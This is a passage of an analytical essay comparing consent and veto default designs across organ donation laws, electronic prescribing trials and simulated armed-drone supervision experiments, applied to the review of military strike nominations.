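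Johnson and Goldstein then compared European countries. In the four with opt-in laws, the share of people who had agreed to donate ranged from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. In the seven with opt-out laws, the share who counted as consenting ranged from 86% in Sweden to nearly 100% in Austria. The opt-in figures include only people who registered a yes, while the opt-out figures include everyone who did not register a no, even people who had never heard of the rule. Getting people to register is also difficult. When the Netherlands set up its register in 1998, it sent more than 12 million letters in a country of 15.8 million people, and the share who agreed to donate did not change.

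The gap in actual donors was much smaller. Using data from 1991 to 2001 and allowing for differences in religion, education and transplant services, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 14.1 deceased donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, a difference of 16%. Abadie and Gay (2006), in *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation*, studied 22 countries over ten years and found that donation rates were roughly 25 to 30% higher under opt-out laws, after allowing for other influences on donation.

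Simple comparisons can make opt-out laws look even better. According to *Approaching the Families of Potential Deceased Organ Donors*, 19 European countries with opt-out laws had 27.4 deceased donors per million people in 2017, compared with 12.1 in 11 countries with opt-in laws. But countries that adopt an opt-out law often improve their transplant services at about the same time. Countries also differ in their intensive-care capacity and in how much people trust the health service. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019*, an article on the English law, lists these among the reasons it is so hard to isolate the default's effect.

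Later comparisons between countries have given mixed results. Shepherd, O'Carroll and Ferguson (2014) covered 48 countries over 13 years in *An international comparison of deceased and living organ donation/transplant rates*, and their results suggest that opt-out laws may increase donation after death but reduce donation by living people. More recently, Arshad and colleagues compared OECD countries and found no significant difference in deceased donation between those with opt-out and opt-in systems.

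### Countries that changed their default

A country that switches from opt-in to opt-out offers a better test, because its culture and hospitals do not change overnight. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, followed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after their switches. The odds of donation were rising by about 2.7% a year across the five countries regardless of the law, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the new default's effect. After allowing for this trend and for the pandemic, the researchers estimated that switching lowered the odds of donation by 1.7%, with a credible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. They also found no sign of a delayed benefit.

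The estimate is an average, so one country, such as Wales, which switched in 2015, could still have gained. It also covers only five of the 39 opt-out countries the researchers identified, because most of the others had switched before reliable records began. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed earlier evidence and judged opt-out laws a promising way to increase donation, provided governments also support families and improve hospital care. The two conclusions differ partly because, according to Dallacker and colleagues, the earlier before-and-after studies did not account for existing trends.

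Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out laws between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in laws. Switching was associated with a 7% increase in deceased donors, which was not statistically significant, and a significant 29% fall in living donors. In further studies, Güntürkün and colleagues found that people were less willing to make an altruistic living donation under an opt-out law, because they believed more strongly that deceased donors would meet the need. A default can therefore affect decisions it does not govern.

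England and the Netherlands both switched to opt-out organ donation in 2020. Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) report what followed in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*.

| | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Families who agreed when approached, 2019 | 68% | 42% |
| Families who agreed when approached, 2025 | 57% | 56% |
| Overall consent rate, 2017–2019 | 37% | 34% |
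| Overall consent rate, 2022–2025 | 36% | 36% |

The number of deceased donors in England fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,043 in 2020 and had recovered only to 1,207 by 2025. The new opt-out law was probably not the main reason, since it took effect during the first months of the pandemic and public opinion of the health service later worsened. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the drop in family consent. The figures therefore show neither harm nor gain from the new default.

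The Dutch figures for families look much better than the English ones, but part of the improvement comes from a change in who gets asked. The Netherlands asked every adult to register a decision and recorded those who did not reply as having "no objection". Many people refused, and the share of potential donors in intensive care with a registered refusal rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. Hospitals stopped approaching many of these patients' families, which removed likely refusals from the family figures. The overall consent rate, which includes everyone who was medically suitable, rose slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Dutch donor numbers increased, but Jansen and colleagues point to other causes as well, including donation after euthanasia and better ways of preserving organs.

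The Dutch reform also changed the default and, at the same time, put the question directly to everyone. Asking everyone reduced the number of people who gave no answer, but 24% of the population still did not respond and is now on the register as "no objection".

### Why consent moves more than transplants

A register entry is only the first of several conditions for a transplant, and very few people die in circumstances that allow donation. In 2025, the English audit of deaths in intensive care and emergency departments covered 27,865 people, of whom 5,714 were potential donors. An opt-out law changes the recorded status of tens of millions of people, but it can affect donation only in this small group.

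For this group, the family usually has a say. England's opt-out law is "soft", meaning that staff still approach the relatives, who can in practice override even a registered yes. Families generally agree if the person had registered a wish to donate, but fewer than half agree if the person had registered nothing. Fewer than half also agree for people in the Dutch "no objection" group.

The families' caution makes sense, because silence is weak evidence of a wish to donate. An unwilling person would not register a yes under an opt-in law, but someone who registers nothing under an opt-out law may be willing, undecided or unaware of the rule. Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments by Lin and colleagues in which people saw a presumed wish to donate as weaker and more ambiguous than a stated one. Switching to opt-out therefore adds many presumed consents, but each is less persuasive to the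 families who make the decision.

An official working group on donation in the United Kingdom advised hospital staff talking to grieving relatives not to mention deemed consent, the English term for consent inferred from silence. The group feared that raising the law might provoke resistance.

Under an opt-in law, relatives can also agree to donation on behalf of someone who never registered, so a missing registration does not always prevent a donation. The default decides the outcome only when neither the dead person nor the family has expressed a preference. Molina-Pérez and colleagues, cited by Dallacker and colleagues, estimated that changing the default alone would increase organ recovery by no more than 5% where hospitals respect the family's wishes.

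Hospitals also limit how many donations take place, since they have to identify a potential donor in time, have trained staff speak to the family, and carry out the operation. Spain has the highest donation rate in the world and is the usual example given in support of opt-out laws. It passed its law in 1979, but donation began to rise only ten years later, after the country had built a network of transplant coordinators and begun training programmes.

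### Defaults in a chain of approvals

Military approval chains also have several gates, and the effect of a default at one gate depends on the later ones. In the earlier model of a hundred nominations, the first reviewer does not respond to 20, of which 18 are valid targets and 2 are invalid. A consent design stops these 20 at the first gate, while a veto design passes them to the next, which might be a commander who has to approve each strike explicitly.

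If the commander rejects 60% of invalid targets and 10% of valid ones, the veto design at the first gate adds 16.2 valid strikes and 0.8 wrong ones. The break-even ratio of valid to wrong strikes rises from 9 to about 20, so a careful second check makes the veto design safer at the first gate. If the commander instead refuses half of the unanswered nominations without being able to tell valid targets from invalid ones, the veto design adds 9 valid strikes and 1 wrong one, which is half the effect at the same ratio of 9.

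The commander may also approve everything that arrives, assuming the first reviewer has checked it. Then all 20 unanswered nominations become strikes. Families avoid this mistake because they know whether their relative registered a wish. A commander can avoid it only if the screen separates nominations that somebody approved from those that nobody answered. If it marks both as "cleared", the commander will treat unanswered nominations as if someone had considered and approved them.

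Limited capacity can also change the result. Suppose there is no second check, but there are only enough aircraft for 50 strikes, and planners pick targets at random from the nominations that passed the first gate. The consent design then leads to about 47.8 valid strikes and 2.2 wrong ones, and the veto design to about 47.2 and 2.8. The veto design can no longer increase the number of strikes, but it still adds unexamined targets to the pool, which slightly raises the share of strikes that are wrong. A shortage of aircraft is therefore more troubling than a shortage of transplant surgeons, because a larger donor register does not cause surgeons to operate on the wrong patients.

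Organ donation differs from strike approval because people have years to register, and families decide whether to honour a wish, not whether a nomination is accurate. The donation figures therefore cannot supply numbers for a strike model. They do show that recorded consent can change by more than 80 percentage points with little or no change in the final outcome when later checks are independent and the people making them know what silence means. Where the default is the last gate before launch, no later check can offset its effect.

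### A trained reviewer facing a countdown

Defaults influence trained professionals too, as doctors' responses to prescribing software show. But some of the reasons people stay off a donor register barely apply to a reviewer at a screen. Reviewers cannot put the decision off for years, as people do with a donor form, because the review window is short and answering is their job. The effort of changing the default also matters little if "yes" and "no" take one keystroke each, though it would matter if a veto required a written justification and silence did not.

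Attention and the mental effort of judging the target matter far more, because both affect r, the chance that a person judges the target in time. White and colleagues found that short decision times strengthen defaults. This is the most relevant laboratory result here, although their participants were not trained to make fast decisions under pressure.

Reviewers may well read the default as a recommendation. They can take a veto design as a sign that commanders trust the software and expect most nominations to go ahead, which would lower d, the chance that a reviewer objects to an invalid target. This effect probably depends on how much reviewers trust whoever chose the default.

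The case for a reference-point effect is weaker. People choose between light bulbs by preference, while reviewers have rules for identifying a target, which should leave less room for the default to shape the answer. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that a nudge's influence depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. This suggests that a default influences reviewers most when a target is ambiguous and least when it is obvious. A countdown to launch might still lead the reviewer to look first for signs that the truck is a launcher, and the reviewer might run out of time before looking for signs that it is not. No experiment described here tested this.

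Omission bias could affect reviewers under either design. In a veto design, a reviewer who stops a strike on a real launcher may feel responsible for the rockets it fires later, while one who lets a strike on a vegetable truck go ahead can blame the software. In a consent design, doing nothing may feel safer. The bias would therefore add wrong strikes under a veto design and missed strikes under a consent design. It may be weaker in reviewers than in the volunteers Ritov and Baron studied, because reviewers have a duty to answer and superiors can treat silence as a failure to do the job, but only if the organisation investigates unanswered nominations as seriously as mistaken answers.

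## Default orders in electronic prescribing

Doctors and nurses who order treatment on a computer are more like strike reviewers than people filling in a donor register are. They are trained for the work, make similar decisions many times a day, often in a hurry, and harm someone else when they make a mistake. Their orders are also recorded, so researchers can change a default in a working hospital and measure how the orders change.

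### Where the default sits on an order screen

To prescribe a drug, a clinician finds it in the patient's electronic health record, fills in form fields such as the dose and number of tablets, and signs the order. Orders for tests, vaccinations and specialist consultations work much the same way. A hospital can set defaults at several points in this process.

| Arrangement | Example | If the clinician does nothing |
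|---|---|---|
| Prefilled field | The form opens with "10 tablets" already entered | No prescription goes out |
| Opt-out checkbox | A signed prescription is for the generic drug unless the clinician ticks a box | No prescription goes out |
| Prepared order | A vaccine order waits for a signature | The patient gets no vaccine |
| Required answer | A prompt asks the clinician to accept or cancel an order | The clinician cannot continue |
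| Automatic order | A specialist consultation goes ahead unless the clinician cancels it | The consultation goes ahead |

Only the automatic order is a veto design. The prepared order is a consent design, and the required answer is a forced choice. Prefilled fields and checkboxes belong to orders that somebody still has to sign. The earlier model left out their effect, which is that even a reviewer who answers every nomination may leave some details as the software set them. A nomination screen could prefill the weapon or the time of attack, for example, and those settings could affect the strike under either a veto or a consent design.

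### Generic drugs and other routine choices

In November 2014 the University of Pennsylvania Health System added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen. Unless the physician ticked it, the prescription was for the generic equivalent, even if the physician had picked a brand name. A study led by Mitesh Patel, *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016), measured the effect on drugs for ten common conditions. The generic share rose immediately from 75% to 98%, according to *Changing EHR Default Options Increases Generic Prescribing* (2016), a summary by CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the same university.

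An earlier redesign had a much smaller effect, raising generic prescribing by 5.4 percentage points. When internal medicine physicians searched for a brand name, the screen listed only generic equivalents, and they had to click another tab to see the brands. The checkbox may have worked better because physicians could keep searching for the brand names they remembered and still end up prescribing the generic.

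Physicians had little reason to override the default, since a generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand, so the 98% is probably close to the most a default can achieve. The figure comes from a before-and-after comparison, but a gradual trend would not explain such a sudden jump.

One hospital study tested cause and effect more directly by introducing a default and then removing it. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a systematic review, describes the study, which used a default order for a platelet count after a blood transfusion. Clinicians ordered the count for 7% of patients before the change, 59.4% while the default was in place and 7.5% after its removal, so they had apparently not formed a habit of ordering it. All nine studies of default changes in the review reported improvements, although the reviewers judged three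 to be at serious risk of bias. The uniformly positive results may also mean that hospitals publish their failures less often.

A default can also make clinicians treat different patients more alike. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* followed more than 24,000 prescriptions for cholesterol-lowering statins before and after a 90-day supply became the default. The share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Hispanic patients had been 19.9 percentage points less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get the longer supply, and this gap shrank to 6.9 points. The longer supply did not seem to keep patients on the wrong drug, since fewer than 3% changed the type or strength of their statin within 90 days, both before and after the change. In strike review, a default might reduce the differences between strict and lenient reviewers, but if the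 default were wrong, more of them would make the same mistake.

### Default quantities of opioids

HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) describes a study in which Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues varied the default number of opioid tablets for patients leaving two emergency departments, at the University of California, San Francisco, Medical Center and at Highland Hospital. The usual defaults had been 12 or 20 tablets. The researchers randomly assigned four-week periods to defaults of 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or to a blank field that forced the clinician to type a number. The analysis covered 4,320 prescriptions written by 104 clinicians, who did not know about the study.

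For each extra tablet in the default, clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average, or 0.08 more after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Among the 15 possible pairs of the six default settings, clinicians prescribed fewer tablets under the lower default in eight pairs and more in one, while the other six showed no difference, according to Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020).

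Clinicians prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of either 10 or 15, so raising the default from 10 to 15 made little difference. They prescribed 2.9 fewer with a default of 5 than with the old default of 20, but this comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign the 20-tablet setting at random.

If we take the result at face value, lowering the default by 15 tablets lowered the average prescription by about three. The clinicians, who had seen the patients and signed the prescriptions, offset roughly four-fifths of the change through their own choices. The default still influenced them, but much less than the checkbox had influenced the choice between brand-name and generic drugs.

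A larger trial also found a modest effect. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* covered 32 primary care sites, four emergency departments and 21,331 prescriptions. A default of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 or fewer tablets by 7.6 percentage points. The researchers found no significant difference in patients' use of health services.

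Other hospitals have switched between a default number and a blank field. When two emergency departments replaced manual entry with a default of 10, the share of 10-tablet prescriptions rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, according to *Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*. Opioid prescribing also fell when another emergency department removed its default number, according to Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026) in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*. The two results are compatible if a blank field leads to smaller prescriptions than a high default but larger ones than a low default. However, Lord and colleagues compared only the four months before and after the change at a single hospital, so other causes are possible.

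The effect of a default may last for years. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* found that the average opioid prescription after surgery was 35% smaller over the five years after a health system lowered its default. Some of this decline probably had other causes, because the number of opioid prescriptions in Connecticut fell by 20% between 2017 and 2021.

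Clinicians seem to follow a default most closely when they have no strong reason to prefer something else. *Addressing 'hard-to-fund' research questions in bowel research* (Chapman, Bisset and colleagues, 2026) describes trials that use this tendency. When nobody knows which of two standard treatments is better, researchers randomly vary which one is the default and compare how patients do. They measure the strength of a default by how seldom clinicians or patients override it. In a pilot breast surgery trial that removes the drug gabapentin from template prescriptions, the strength so far is above 80%. This pattern in prescribing fits the earlier suggestion that defaults influence strike reviewers most on ambiguous targets, which also most need a careful second judgement.

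### Consultations that go ahead unless cancelled

Palliative care aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness, but doctors often consult its specialists late or not at all. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a veto design at 11 American hospitals. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The hospitals began with usual care, in which a clinician had to order the consultation. At randomly chosen times, they switched to an automatic order that the clinician could cancel. The main analysis covered the 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours.

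The share of patients who had a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%. Clinicians cancelled only 9.6% of the automatic orders, according to Healio (2024), and 53.1% of these cancellations were made because the patient had no palliative care needs at the time. Although most orders stood, fewer than half of the patients saw a specialist. Raeke (2024), in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care*, suggests that a shortage of staff may be one reason. The researchers had neither encouraged the hospitals to hire more staff nor prevented them from doing so.

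The default did not change length of stay, the trial's main outcome. A secondary analysis estimated that the consultation shortened the stay by 9.6% for patients who had one only because of the default, but this estimate relies on stronger assumptions than a direct comparison of the two groups. The default raised the odds of leaving with a do-not-resuscitate order by 40% and the odds of moving to hospice care by 30%. Similar shares of patients died in hospital, 4.7% with the default and 4.2% without it.

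The trial in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) is the most like strike review because software chose the patients. Every Sunday, an algorithm searched the records of people with advanced lung or digestive cancers who had appointments that week and picked out those who seemed to need palliative care. At clinics using the veto design, the clinician received a message explaining the choice and had 48 hours to opt out by replying with a reason. If the clinician did not reply, a nurse called the patient and offered a visit.

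Parikh and colleagues randomly assigned 15 clinics, with 562 patients, to this procedure or to usual care. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients in the veto group had completed a palliative care visit, compared with 8.3% under usual care. Clinicians vetoed 31 of the 296 referrals (10.5%).

It is unclear how many of the other 265 referrals the clinicians considered. If they read every message, they objected to 10.5% of the referrals they considered. If they read only half, they objected to 21%, and the unread half probably contained about 31 more referrals they would have vetoed. Knowing how many messages the clinicians opened would narrow this down, although they may have opened some without considering the referral.

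Patients whose orders were vetoed did not differ meaningfully from the others in their recorded characteristics. The vetoes may have depended more on the clinician's attitude than on the patient, or on facts not included in the comparison. There were also only 31 vetoes, which could be too few to reveal real differences.

The patients could still refuse, and 37.4% of those the nurse approached did, whereas the people affected by a strike have no chance to refuse it.

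Among patients who died during the study, 6.5% in the veto group had received cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% under usual care. The researchers regard such late treatment as low-value care. They found no difference in quality of life, but about half of the follow-up answers were missing after 24 weeks.

Neither palliative care trial isolates the effect of the default. Under usual care, clinicians had to think of the consultation themselves, while the veto design both proposed it and made it the default. In the trial by Parikh and colleagues, a nurse also arranged the visit. The gains of 27 and 36 percentage points therefore cannot be used to estimate what would change if a military switched from consent to veto while keeping the same nominations.

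A default can also fail to change treatment. *Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation* (Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,412 patients on ventilators in 12 intensive care units. Guidelines favour small breaths for these patients. Some units used an order form with a small breath size already filled in, while others asked clinicians to justify a large one in writing. Six months later, all units also began asking for a justification when staff recorded a large breath size. Patients received small breaths 47% to 58% of the time, depending on the group, and the differences were not statistically significant.

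The results varied between the units. Interviews with staff suggested several reasons, including clinicians' experience, how well different professions worked together and the COVID-19 pandemic. A ventilator order also involves more people than a prescription, because respiratory therapists carry it out. A prefilled setting on a nomination might likewise have little effect if the crew carrying out the strike chooses its own.

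### Prompts that require an answer

Some hospitals use a forced choice, which medical researchers call "active choice". Kim, Day and colleagues (2018) studied an example in *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time*. At three primary care practices, software checked whether a patient was due for an influenza vaccine and prompted the medical assistant to accept or cancel an order. If the assistant accepted, the physician still had to review and sign the order, so the workflow combined a forced choice with a consent design.

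Vaccine orders rose by 9.5 percentage points at the three practices that used the prompt, relative to eight that did not. The three had chosen to adopt it, so they may have been keener on vaccination. But the two groups had shown similar trends over the previous two years, which makes this less of a concern.

An earlier version sent the prompt to physicians as well as assistants, and orders rose by 6.6 points. Physicians complained of alert fatigue, and staff were unsure who should answer. Sending the prompt only to assistants solved both problems. In strike review, showing a question to two officers could create the same confusion, with each expecting the other to answer.

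Vaccination orders became more common at every hour of the day after the prompt appeared, but they still declined as the day went on. Across all the practices and years, orders fell from about 44% of patients early in the morning to 32% at 4 p.m., with a small recovery after lunch. Kim and colleagues suggest that physicians fall behind schedule or tire of making decisions, which could affect their answers even when a prompt requires one. Differences between patients could also contribute to the decline.

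Prompts may help busy physicians most. *Phenotyping physician practice patterns and associations with response to a nudge* looked again at the influenza prompt and found that vaccine orders rose by 7.9 percentage points among physicians with heavy workloads, but did not clearly rise among the rest. This would make sense if busy physicians had been forgetting the vaccine while the others had already been considering it.

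Active-choice prompts have had mixed success with other kinds of care. In a 2023 trial with 158 clinicians, which combined a prompt about statins with monthly comparisons between colleagues, the share of patients who started the drug rose by 5.5 percentage points, according to *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*. For cancer screening, Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues (2019) followed 69,916 patients at 25 practices in *Association of an Active Choice Intervention in the Electronic Health Record*. Clinicians ordered more breast and bowel cancer tests after the prompt was introduced, but, as with organ donation, the final result changed less than the recorded decision, and the number of patients who completed a test within a year did not rise significantly.

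A prepared order that waits for a signature still requires the clinician's approval, but the clinician does not have to remember or type it. Contagion's *Multicomponent Nudges Increase Influenza Immunization* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Mehta and colleagues that included such an order for influenza vaccine at clinics in Philadelphia and Seattle. Clinicians could sign or cancel the order. They also received monthly comparisons with their colleagues, and patients received text messages before their visits. The chance that a clinician ordered the vaccine was 34.7% with this package and 27.6% without it, and the chance that the patient received it was 31.4% with the package and 26.4% without. Proposing an action can therefore increase how often it happens even when it still needs approval, although the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the prepared order.

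Automatic orders produced larger gains than these prompts, but the figures don't show which design works better because the trials involved different patients and kinds of care. Palliative care specialists or nurses also followed up the automatic orders, while a vaccine order still depended on the patient agreeing during the visit. A trial planned for 181 primary care practices should at least separate the effect of a warning from the effect of having to answer it. According to its protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, some clinicians will see only a flag on patients whom software has judged to be at high risk of an overdose. Others will see the same flag with prompts that require a choice and ask for a justification.

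### When the default is wrong

In most of these studies, the default was the option the researchers wanted clinicians to choose, but a default can also be wrong for the patient. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, analysed 324 reports of medical errors involving default values in health records. Of these, 200 concerned treatment at the wrong time, 71 concerned wrong doses, and 28 concerned functions that stop a drug automatically. The agency identified a source of the wrong data in 168 reports, and in 128 of those somebody had failed to change a default.

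Only four of the 324 reports described harm to a patient, all of it temporary. One patient received too much muscle relaxant because someone accepted a default dose that was higher than intended. Another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time was too soon after the previous dose. Both defaults led to an unwanted action, as a veto design does when a reviewer overlooks a wrong nomination.

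In the third case, an antibiotic that the patient still needed stopped automatically because nobody had renewed it, and the patient's temperature spiked. In the fourth, a default note assigned a drug to respiratory therapy, so the nurses did not give it, wrongly believing that the respiratory therapists would. The patient's sodium level kept rising.

In 19 reports the clinician had entered the right value but the software overwrote it, and in 16 the software filled in a field that the user had left blank. The agency advised hospitals to check whether staff can easily tell which values a person entered and which the system supplied. The same advice applies to nominations, where software may have filled in details such as the location.

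These reports do not show how often clinicians catch an unsuitable default. A clinician who notices a wrong dose and corrects it has no error to report, and mistakes that nobody notices also go unreported. The small share of harmful cases is hard to interpret too, because most of the errors concerned timing and many may have been trivial.

The trials didn't measure the missing figure, which corresponds to d in the earlier model, the chance of objecting to an invalid target. Measuring it requires knowing which proposals were invalid. Parikh and colleagues came close to having this information. Before any message went out, a staff member checked the algorithm's scores against the patients' charts and removed patients whose scores were inaccurate. This protected patients and saved clinicians' time, but clinicians never had the chance to catch these errors. The 10.5% veto rate is therefore the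 rate at which clinicians disagreed with proposals that had already passed one check.

The opioid study gives only a rough indication of how well clinicians catch unsuitable defaults. Defaults of 5 and 20 tablets cannot both suit the same patient, and clinicians corrected for most, but not all, of the difference. They may have entered their usual number without noticing that the default was unsuitable.

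### How far the comparison goes

Most medical orders leave time for a correction. A pharmacist can question a prescription, a patient can decline a consultation, and a doctor can change a drug that does not work. Some harm is permanent, but a clinician who leaves a poor default in place can often fix the mistake the next day. A wrong strike cannot be undone, although an investigation may prevent another. Clinicians in the cancer trial also had 48 hours to object, while a strike reviewer may have a minute.

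Hospitals usually choose a default because evidence or guidelines already favour it for most patients. Trials can therefore count each patient who gets the default as a success, even though it may be wrong for a few of them. In a strike decision, no guideline can establish that a particular truck is a rocket launcher. The software may be right about most trucks, but the reviewer has to find the ones it gets wrong, and high uptake of the default does not show whether the reviewer found them.

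Errors also have different consequences in the two settings. An unneeded palliative care consultation takes up a specialist's time and may distress the patient, but a hospital might accept several of them to reach one patient who would otherwise go without. A veto design can therefore be worthwhile even if clinicians ignore many of the messages. A commander who weighs civilian deaths heavily may not accept a similar trade-off for strikes.

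## Experiments with operators supervising simulated drones

Drone-supervision experiments resemble strike review more closely than electronic prescribing does. Operators watch several aircraft, have seconds rather than days to object, and in some studies fire simulated weapons. The research began because each drone needed a crew of several people, and armed forces wanted a single operator to run multiple drones. An operator with four aircraft will sometimes be busy with one when another needs a decision, and the default then determines what the other aircraft does.

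### Early results in favour of consent

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Ruff, Narayanan and Draper asked 12 participants to supervise one to four simulated aircraft. They compared manual control with a consent design and a veto design, and made the software's advice correct either always or 95% of the time. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), a review of such experiments by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, reports that the consent design produced the best performance scores, the most trust and the best ratings of situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

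In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell point out a drawback of the study by Ruff and colleagues, which set one level of automation for the whole job. The result therefore can't show whether the veto design did its harm in choosing routes, handling targets or both.

Accounts of a 2004 follow-up experiment disagree. Cummings and Mitchell report that it found no difference between the designs. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences*, reports that the veto design led to more work and poorer performance. The 2007 review, which Cummings and Mitchell co-wrote, cites both experiments as favouring the wait-for-approval design. Reynolds also reports that participants in the follow-up usually dealt with images themselves instead of leaving them to the software. If so, few proposals went ahead unanswered,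 and any disadvantage of the veto design probably came from its effect on how people worked.

### Four armed drones and a 30-second veto

Mitchell and colleagues had 12 participants supervise four simulated armed drones. Nine of the participants were serving officers or in officer training. They all practised for 90 to 120 minutes and then ran two 30-minute sessions. The drones flew planned routes to 19 targets and had 20 seconds to fire at each. Orders changed seven times in the quieter session and 13 times in the busier one, for example when a new threat appeared. Each participant worked at one of four levels of automation, with three people at each level.

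| Level | What the operator saw | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of times | The operator |
| Passive | A colour-coded timeline | The operator |
| Active | The timeline, with suggestions for delaying targets to avoid busy periods | The operator |
| Super active | The timeline, with countdown boxes | The software, unless the operator vetoed it within up to 30 seconds |

Only the super-active level was a veto design. Mitchell and colleagues did not test a level at which the software proposed a shot and waited for approval, because they thought it too similar to the levels they did test. But at the other three levels, a drone fired only on the operator's command, so a distracted operator caused a missed strike, as under a wait-for-approval design. The passive level is the best comparison with the super-active level because both used the same timeline.

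The veto group had the best scores, but the differences among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.076). In the busier session, the veto group did significantly better than the active group but not the manual or passive groups. The active group did badly because its members kept requesting delays to repair the whole schedule and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. This problem came from a scheduling aid and had little to do with firing by hand.

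The scoring also favoured the veto design. A valid strike earned 45 points on average, and a wrong strike lost 45. Each session had 19 targets, of which headquarters cancelled two or three. If distracted operators overlooked valid and cancelled targets equally often, automatic firing would add roughly five to ten valid strikes for each wrong one. Under the earlier model, the veto design would then score much higher with a 45-point penalty. It would still score higher if the penalty were four times as large, but not if it were more than ten times as large.

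### Eight wrong strikes

Mitchell and colleagues write in their summary that drones destroyed more friendly targets at the veto level. In their detailed results, they describe these as targets that headquarters had already taken off the list. A chat message with an audible alert told the operator of each cancellation, so the operator had to act on the message in time but did not have to identify the target.

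The operators made eight such errors, seven of them in the busier session. Of those seven, the manual group made the most and the passive and active groups tied for the fewest, so the veto group made at most three. Automation level had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.878).

With so few errors, the test had little chance of detecting a difference between the designs. Each group of three people had about nine opportunities for a wrong strike in the busier session. Even if the veto group made three errors in nine and another group made none, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small numbers, would give p = 0.21. If a veto design tripled the risk of striking a cancelled target, from one in nine to one in three, a comparison this size would detect the difference only about 7% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about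 200 invalid targets under each design.

These calculations treat each opportunity as independent, but one careless operator can make several errors, so the real study was probably even less informative than they suggest. Its results are compatible with a veto design that triples wrong strikes, makes no difference, or reduces them.

Trust in the software does not easily explain the manual group's errors. These operators had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, yet they hit more cancelled targets than the veto group did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they were overloaded, or had settled into a way of scanning the display that made such errors more likely. They suggest that the veto group was complacent. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the errors, of which there were only a handful.

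In their later article, Cummings and Mitchell conclude that there was evidence of automation bias. They add that a veto design may not be feasible where a mistaken action has severe consequences, as in releasing a weapon. That may be good advice given the harm a wrong strike does, but this experiment does not show that the veto design causes more wrong strikes.

The veto group stopped most of the cancelled strikes. Its members correctly halted arming or firing 13 times, five times with the countdown boxes and eight times by removing the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that the operators understood the situation and were not just clicking on boxes. A log of vetoes alone would have missed the eight removals.

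The findings on situation awareness also need caution. The veto group had the best ratings for understanding the current situation, though not for predicting what would happen next. But the ratings depended partly on how long drones sat at targets because the operator had not noticed they were there. Software that fires by itself removes many of these delays, whatever the operator knows. The researchers also tested awareness with questions in the chat window, but dropped the answers because these did not agree with the ratings. In the later article, Cummings and Mitchell attribute the same p-values to the chat questions, so it is unclear which measure the p-values describe.

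### Waiting times

Mitchell and colleagues counted a drone as waiting whenever it needed the operator's attention to continue its mission. They divided the waits by cause and found these averages per 30-minute session.

| Cause of the wait | Average time |
|---|---|
| The operator had not noticed the problem | 264 seconds |
| The operator was working on the problem | 82 seconds |
| The operator was busy with another drone | 35 seconds |

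Total waiting time was shortest under the veto design. The difference was statistically significant against the manual group (p = 0.022), but not quite against the active group (p = 0.053) or the passive group (p = 0.078). Part of this advantage is automatic, because waiting time includes the time a drone spends over its target awaiting the command to fire, and a veto design fires without a command. Shorter waits therefore do not show that the operators made better or faster decisions about what to strike.

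The causes of the waits affect estimates of r, the chance that a reviewer reaches a judgement in time. In the earlier queueing model, the reviewer always knows which nominations are waiting. Here, unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, far more than queues did. A real reviewer might therefore leave more nominations unanswered than the queueing formulas predict, and a clearer alert could then help more than a longer review window.

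The veto freed less of the operators' attention than one might expect. Mitchell and colleagues measured spare attention by how quickly people answered the chat questions, and the veto group took about as long as the manual group. They suggest that operators who no longer armed and fired the weapons had to work harder to keep track of what the drones were doing.

### How many drones one person can supervise

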